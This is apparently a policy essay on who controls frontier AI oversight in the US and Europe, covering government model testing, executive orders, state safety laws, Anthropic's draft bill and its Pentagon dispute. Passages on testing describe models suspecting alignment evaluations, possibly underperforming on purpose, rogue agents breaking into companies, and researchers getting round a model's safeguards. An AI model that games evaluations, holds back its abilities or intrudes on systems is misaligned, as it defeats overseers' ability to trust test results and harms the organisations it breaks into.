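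Even with full access, the government would need people and computers. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Garance Burke, Associated Press, ABC News, 2026). The companies it tests are among those spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure.

The government has more expertise than that budget suggests, however. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, employs its own experts in computer intrusion. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) lists several government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that have secure facilities and technical staff and do not rely on developers for money. Wolin's premise was that a state loses its skill by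 handing work to firms, but the United States seems to have kept much of the relevant skill, at least for cyber risks, and to have assigned only a little of it to testing frontier models.

More money and staff would do less to reduce the government's dependence on what the developer says about its model. An evaluator who can only run the model will struggle to tell what data went into training, how the company's engineers use it, or whether customers will get the same version. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part in federal reviews to face more probing questions about such things, including their own attempts to make the model misbehave. But the developer still supplies the answers and may also control what a reviewer can pass on, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the independent evaluator METR had found most informative for a review in November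 2026.

Even if developers handed over everything, tests would still be hard to interpret, because frontier models often suspect that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This suspicion makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the results were wrong, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion.

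Test awareness matters less when evaluators are measuring abilities. A model that writes a working cyberattack during a test can write one, whether or not it believed it was being tested, although a model that held back would look weaker than it is. Test awareness is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether an AI agent will break into a system that nobody told it to enter. The US government mostly tests abilities, so it avoids part of the problem. But the incidents that caused alarm in the summer of 2026, when rogue agents broke into real companies, were failures of behaviour.

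Models can also recognize when developers are testing them, so this problem isn't evidence of symbiosis between developers and the government. But developers have records of how their models behave with real customers, which a government evaluator would have to ask for.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It concerns cybersecurity, and most of it tells agencies to defend government networks and other important systems. One section deals with the release of frontier models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

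1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark, a way of measuring how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
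4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The developer decides whether to begin and can stop at any step. The 30 days are a maximum with no minimum, so a developer could offer only two days. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, but nobody has to publish the test results. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but dangerously good at biology would not receive the label, though CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

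The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency waiting for a model has a reason to overlook its flaws, though it also has a reason to look for them because its own staff will rely on the model. An outside assessor could help show whether the agency had overlooked any flaws.

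Nothing in the section of Trump's order on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still considers the order significant because it creates procedures for reviewing models before release, and this administration previously had few. A later Congress could make the same review compulsory.

### A framework the public cannot read

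The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that officials had finished the voluntary framework on time. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. In October, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

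Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them. But a government can keep the questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a review lasts, and what follows from a bad result. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework, while the government had mostly left out open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change. Groups on the left and the right were calling for the framework's release.

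This resembles Wolin's premise about secrecy, in which the firms know something the public does not. It also fits Stigler's theory of regulation, because a company that has read the rules can prepare for them while its smaller rivals have to guess what they say. Congressional oversight would weaken the comparison with Wolin, but the White House would not say who had read the framework, so outsiders could not tell whether any legislators had.

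### Can the government stop a release?

The June order included no mechanism for blocking a model, but ten days later the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on its existing power over exports, which Trump's order had left intact. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

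OpenAI also gave way that month. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), under pressure from the administration it at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. Two leading developers had therefore accepted limits on releases they wanted to make. By the veto test, this counts against the claim that the firms dominate the state.

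The Anthropic case looks worse for the government when we consider where its information came from. The government had the power to withdraw a model, but the finding that prompted the directive reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The administration considered the flaw grave, while Anthropic considered it narrow and said that other public models had the same weaknesses. The public had no independent test result to help it judge between them.

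Officials also used export controls to gain access. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The order Trump had signed four weeks earlier did not authorise such approvals.

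Even before this, TechTarget questioned whether the June order would be voluntary in practice for companies that wanted federal contracts. What happened to Anthropic gave every developer a further reason to cooperate, so developers do not simply set the terms. But officials who have to threaten or bargain for a model still have no settled right to see it. The government can also threaten selectively. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

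### The self-policing accord

On 29 September 2026, the administration turned to the developers to oversee themselves. At a White House meeting, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised "robust internal controls". An independent external auditor would assess these controls, and a committee of each company's board would evaluate the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it.

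The accord adds little to the government's knowledge or its power to stop a release. The auditors report to the company's board, and the companies were already taking or had promised some of the measures. In November, Burke found that the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time". A law that required the audits and sent the results to a regulator would do much more than the accord.

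Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord's aim of balancing regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, an example either of them could have cited.

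That decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release voluntarily. It also shows the power that republican theorists worry about, because no rule in the accord would have stopped OpenAI's executives from deciding the other way.

### CAISSI and the White House

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause publishing reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. People inside the White House were fighting over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised the matter with two of the officials responsible in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) of 26 June, and his office publicly called for the reports to resume.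 More questions from Congress followed in August. The agencies finished the framework that month, but CAISI had not resumed publication by 8 November.

The centre also lacked a permanent leader. In April, a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, both of whom Budd had written to. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told Burke that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

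Some people thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this happened. In the spring of 2026, outsiders could read some of the evaluators' findings, but with no published reports, interference would be hard to detect. An informal reporting line also makes it harder to establish who asked for a change.

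### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing has a large advantage over the alternatives because the government is already doing it. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations without waiting for Congress to pass a law. A statute might have taken years, and its tests might have been obsolete by the time it passed. Officials can adjust an agreement whenever the models change.

Trust may also produce better information than compulsion. A company takes a risk when it hands over a model without safeguards, and it might share less with a body that could punish it. Aviation offers some support for this. American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, partly because doing so can protect them from penalties. But that programme supplements binding safety rules and compulsory accident investigations and does not replace them.

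Evaluators also need classified settings to use what the government knows about weapons and foreign hackers. The agreements allow this, but a law could too. The government already enforces binding security rules on defence contractors that handle secrets.

Speed was a more persuasive reason to do without legislation in 2024 than it is now, because Congress could have written a law during the past two years while the voluntary tests continued. Burke contrasts AI with cars, where federal researchers run crash tests, share the data with the public and set national standards. No one can buy an unreleased model the way those researchers can buy a car from a dealer if they have to.

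The Congressional Research Service warns that the order's voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if reviews are too short to find the risks. Participation has been less of a problem than a sceptic might have predicted in 2024, since CAISI has agreements with five of the largest developers. The definition and the length of reviews are harder to judge because the government has kept the details secret. On balance, the record supports keeping the agreements, but it doesn't justify leaving the government without a legal right to test a model when its developer refuses, which is when testing matters most.

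### Firms, the White House or Congress?

If Wolin is right, public testing is weak because the firms' political power is growing. The June order offers some evidence of this. A draft that the White House rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*. The signed order allows 30 days, which is more than those officials wanted but only a third of the draft's maximum.

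CAISI's troubles are harder to blame on the developers. Administration officials stopped its publications, while OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Days before the Commerce Department's directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Companies may want less in private than they request in public, and Stigler would add that large developers can bear the cost of testing more easily than their rivals. But a firm that wanted to keep public evaluators weak would probably not lobby for their budget.

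Congress could repair much of the damage by funding CAISSI properly and requiring it to publish. The people who could act know what is missing, so the ignorance that Wolin's theory predicts among officials does not explain why Congress has failed to do so. OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre, Budd has complained about the silence, and Congress's own researchers have noted that the order relied on existing funds.

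Lindblom's explanation, that governments defer to business because they need its investment, fits better. At the September meeting, Trump praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth". He also suggested that if local opposition to data centres continued, they would be "forced to go overseas". Investment in those centres was already speeding up the economy and raising share prices. A president who sees AI this way has a reason to keep worrying test results quiet, even if no developer asks him to. This motive is inferred, and the fight inside the White House suggests that officials' struggle for control may explain part of the silence. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration for gutting agencies, for contradictory impulses on regulation, and for its "susceptibility to outside interests". Only the last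 criticism is close to Wolin's explanation.

A defender of Wolin could answer that he never required firms to give orders, and that officials who protect an industry without being asked are acting like partners. This is a fair defence of the weaker version of his theory. Between August 2024 and November 2026, the government gained earlier access to more models, and the largest developers got to read rules that their smaller rivals mostly could not. Citizens lost the published test results, but the White House, not the developers, took them away, and more cooperation from developers would not by itself bring them back.

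## Who writes the rules for frontier developers?

Congress could pass a law that restores the published test results and gives the government a right to test. In the autumn of 2026, one developer was already showing lawmakers its own AI safety bill. The authorship test depends on whose objections prevail in the final text, so a company draft proves little until legislators have acted on it. Company language also becomes public rule less directly. Some laws require a developer to follow a safety plan it wrote itself, and in Europe developers helped negotiate the code that spells out their legal duties.

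### Laws that enforce a developer's own promises

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These frameworks were voluntary, so a company could drop its own at any time. California changed that with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers.

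SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework that covers subjects listed in the law, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the company sets its own thresholds, and a developer that makes weak commitments therefore faces little risk of a penalty. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

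Anthropic's documents show how much California's SB 53 leaves to the company. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Two months later, as SB 53 allowed, it dropped that policy's best-known promise, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

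The law is still worth having. A developer that breaks its word now risks a penalty, not just embarrassment. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it requires each company to have a standard and lets the company write it. The penalty may even encourage companies to write vague standards, because a precise promise is easier to break.

New York's RAISE Act started out stronger. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have applied that ban whatever the developer's own framework said. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, drops the ban and closely follows California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers' main duty is now to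 "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Hochul justified the changes in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by complaining that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The complaint is fair for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", and companies find two similar state laws easier to follow than two different ones. But industry groups had also fought the bill, and a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later campaigned against its sponsor. The public record doesn't show how much the lobbying contributed to the changes,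 which removed the only rule in the bill that set a public standard for releasing a model.

The final law also gives New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so the regulator could eventually demand more than the companies volunteer. Officials in California lack this power. The regulator's new AI office opened registration for large developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and will then have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The public won't see those reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*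 (2026) points out.

Illinois has passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to draft the code, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text that July. Signing is voluntary, but providers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while other providers have to show compliance some other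 way.

So the companies did not write the rules themselves, but they had closer access to the drafters than most participants did. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings.

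The text also became narrower. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made this optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that the drafters were cutting back what legislators had agreed. Google and Meta had publicly criticised the code, but the drafts do not show who asked for which change, and an expert worried mainly about catastrophes might have made the same cut unprompted. The final code does require outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, although some providers had argued that the act did not require this. Signatories also write their own safety frameworks, as in California, but must send them to the Commission's AI Office.

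OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, one of the largest providers, refused, saying that the code went beyond the act. Its refusal suggests that providers did not simply dictate the text.

The EU's AI Act is better evidence against Wolin than the code of practice. In late 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose models to self-regulation, after Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against binding rules. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules and largely won. The rules apply to Meta whether or not it signs the code, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

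### Anthropic's confidential bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Its most disputed part was the procedure for stopping a dangerous model:

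1. An outside evaluator that has registered with the Commerce Department examines the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided the fee does not depend on the results.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk, it must tell the department within 72 hours.
3. The department builds its own case that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
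4. The department petitions a federal court, which decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator and must consider the harm that blocking the model would do.

The draft would also have barred other agencies and officials from suspending a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure and incident-reporting requirements.

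Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it, and thought the bill would probably make an order blocking a model harder to get than it is under existing law.

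Hashim's complaint about rigidity matters most to the question of who writes the rules. The draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Without state laws, only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules. A company that writes such a bill fixes the terms once, when it knows far more about the technology than legislators do.

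The comparison is unfavourable to Anthropic overall, but Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI systems that do AI research. The FRONTIER Act also overrides state frontier laws, so elected legislators can write a bad clause without a company's help. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged that discussion draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still thought its override of state laws made it worse than nothing.

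Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough", and to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators. He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He denied that the bill would replace export controls, the power the government had probably used against Anthropic's models in June. He also said the damage thresholds came from California law. This is accurate but slightly odd, because California had drawn on the companies' voluntary frameworks to decide what a developer should publish, and Anthropic then borrowed California's definition of a catastrophe to decide when the government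 could intervene.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was unpersuaded. He argued that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company, and that an irreversible danger calls for stopping the model before holding the hearing.

On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the draft, that his team had gone beyond its assigned work, and that he had not read the text himself (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). If so, some offices did what Wolin expected and treated a company's help as a normal part of making law. A company's objections may have had even more influence in the Senate. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl that senators from both parties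 had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't say whether Anthropic wanted the bill to be weaker or stronger.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a federal law that differ from the company's draft on most of the disputed points.

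| Subject | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test models; evaluators inside each company have roughly an employee's access |
| Blocking a model | A court order, for imminent risks above fixed thresholds | The government can block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk is unacceptable |
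| State laws | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Free to go further in most areas |

Amodei also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued.

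Criticism may have changed the company's position, or the essay may only reflect the difference between what a chief executive writes for the public and what a policy team writes for Congress. Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legislative language. The revised bill will be better evidence than the essay because it is the text a congressional office can copy.

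David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he argued big labs can absorb fixed costs and small firms cannot. Suppose a required audit costs $5 million. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. The start-up might give up, and the large developer would then have gained from a rule it had asked for.

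That would be capture as Stigler described it. But the argument assumes that the start-up has to buy the audit. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies above $500 million in revenue, and for a company just over that line the same audit would cost one per cent of revenue. Sacks's objection has more force against a federal law without such a threshold, especially for the small custom models that he mentions. A threshold that protects start-ups does not address the danger from small models, which VandeHei and Allen note also worry safety advocates because anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards.

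Other critics were suspicious of the developers themselves. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks's alternative left the companies with more authority. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, he had answered Amodei's September essay by telling the developers to go ahead and slow down by themselves. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, likewise said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. If officials decline to write rules because they fear capture, the companies' internal policies remain the only rules.

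### Lobbyists and former colleagues

Federal disclosures put Meta's spending on lobbying at about $26 million in 2025, the last full year. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, up from less than $300,000 each in 2023. These totals are a poor measure of lobbying on AI safety, because Meta also lobbies on other issues, such as advertising and children's use of social media, and federal filings leave out what companies spend on lobbying state governments, such as California's and New York's. The totals also don't reflect cheaper kinds of influence, such as drafting a bill for a congressional office, which takes a few lawyers' time.

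People move in both directions between the developers and the government. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left for Anthropic the following year. Anthropic also recruited two of Joe Biden's White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had worked on technology and national security. Michael Kratsios, now Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI. In Britain, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025.

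None of these moves is known to have changed a particular rule. Christiano's move shows why a government wants such hires, since few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model. Kelly's is closer to the loss of expertise that Wolin's argument depends on, although one departure could not strip an agency of its skills. These connections also lose their value when the government changes. The Trump administration was hostile to Anthropic despite the company's recruits from the Biden administration, and some of Trump's allies held those hires against it.

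### What policy experts said in 2024

Kevin Wei and colleagues asked directly how capture works in this field. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), they interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried mainly that there would be no regulation, that it would be weak, or that it would stress some goals at the expense of others. The researchers then counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

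| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These are counts of what 17 people believed, so they can't show how often a channel works or whether it changed a law. Their value now is mostly historical. The experts spoke when Congress had no serious frontier bill, so they would naturally have noticed agenda-setting. By late 2026, the arguments were about specific clauses. The Corporate Europe Observatory investigation is closer to what a researcher would need today because it looked at who got into which meeting, but it still measures access rather than effect. To measure effect, someone would have to match each change between drafts of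 a law to the companies' submissions and check whether other groups had asked for the same thing. The European code would be a good place to start because it has three published drafts.

### Conviction, rivalry or fear of something worse

A developer may ask for a strict rule because it believes in the rule, because the rule will hurt a competitor, or because it expects a stricter one otherwise. Its behaviour can provide some evidence of its motive, but its public statements don't, since it would say the same thing in each case.

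A developer acting from conviction should accept disadvantages that its rivals avoid. Anthropic has accepted some. It let outside evaluators into the company, delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, and said it would try a 14-day wait before using a new model for its own research. But these disadvantages look modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland, who favours a pause, supports Amodei's proposals on testing but wants much longer waits. Critics who think Amodei asks for too little are a problem for Sacks's account, since they have no rival business to protect.

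A company that wanted regulation to burden its rivals would oppose exempting developers below a revenue threshold, or push for a lower threshold. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with its revenue threshold, which counts against this motive, at least in California.

A company that fears something worse will offer a moderate rule in exchange for an end to state laws, and will make that rule hard to tighten. Anthropic's October draft did both while a stronger bill was before Congress. Hashim thinks Anthropic wanted protection after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That motive is more sympathetic than profit and, after the events of June, reasonable. But the draft would still make dangerous models harder to stop, whoever built them.

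Whatever its motive, a company controls a rule only if its version is adopted. In 2025, several of the largest technology companies backed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei opposed it publicly, and the Senate struck it from a budget bill 99 to 1. California passed SB 53 with Anthropic's endorsement, over the objections of technology trade groups. The companies were divided in both cases, and some large developers lost while Anthropic won. The authorship test is harder to meet because it requires a binding provision that the leading developers jointly opposed. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with a release ban that might have qualified, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. The United States has no clear example yet. Europe comes closer with the binding duties in the AI Act. Companies fought those duties while legislators were still writing them,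 and Meta cannot escape them by refusing to sign the code.

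## When the US government and a developer disagree, who prevails?

No US law yet binds the leading developers to rules they jointly opposed, but the executive branch has shown that it can punish one of them without a new law. In February 2026, it tried to cut Anthropic out of government work because the company would not let the military use Claude without limits. The dispute is the strongest evidence against Wolin's claim that corporations are the dominant partner. It is also the closest thing to an experiment on the exit test, because the government tried to do without a leading developer.

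### Two limits on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down, relying mostly on undisputed facts. A Pentagon agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer networks, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

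In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer less protection.

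Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. It also could not see what the department typed into Claude, so it might well have learned of a violation from news reports.

The government saw the dispute as a question of who decides. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

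This is a good democratic argument, because voters elect the commander-in-chief but not software executives. Wolin might be expected to have found it persuasive. But Congress would normally decide any limit on the surveillance of citizens, and here a department and its supplier were negotiating one by email.

### Threats, bans and a deal that was "very close"

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree and threatened it with two measures that are hard to reconcile. He might declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created in 2010 to keep hostile suppliers out of sensitive military systems. Or he might declare it essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

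Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael signed a four-page memorandum warning that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

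### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The law that Judge Lin considered in San Francisco covers only certain national security systems. The other, passed in 2018, applies to the whole federal procurement system, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, and challenges to designations under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

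Lin suspended the bans and one designation in March and struck them down on 27 August. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He could say so because the designation under the 2018 law still stood. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

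| Issue | Judge Lin, August | Appeals court majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to disrupt its use |
| Whether Anthropic could interfere | It had no access to deployed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models | It trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model doing what government users asked |
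| A query about Claude's use in a military operation | Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object | The dispute left the department unsure that Claude would perform when needed |
| Fair procedure | The government punished first and gave no prior hearing | Prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision were enough |
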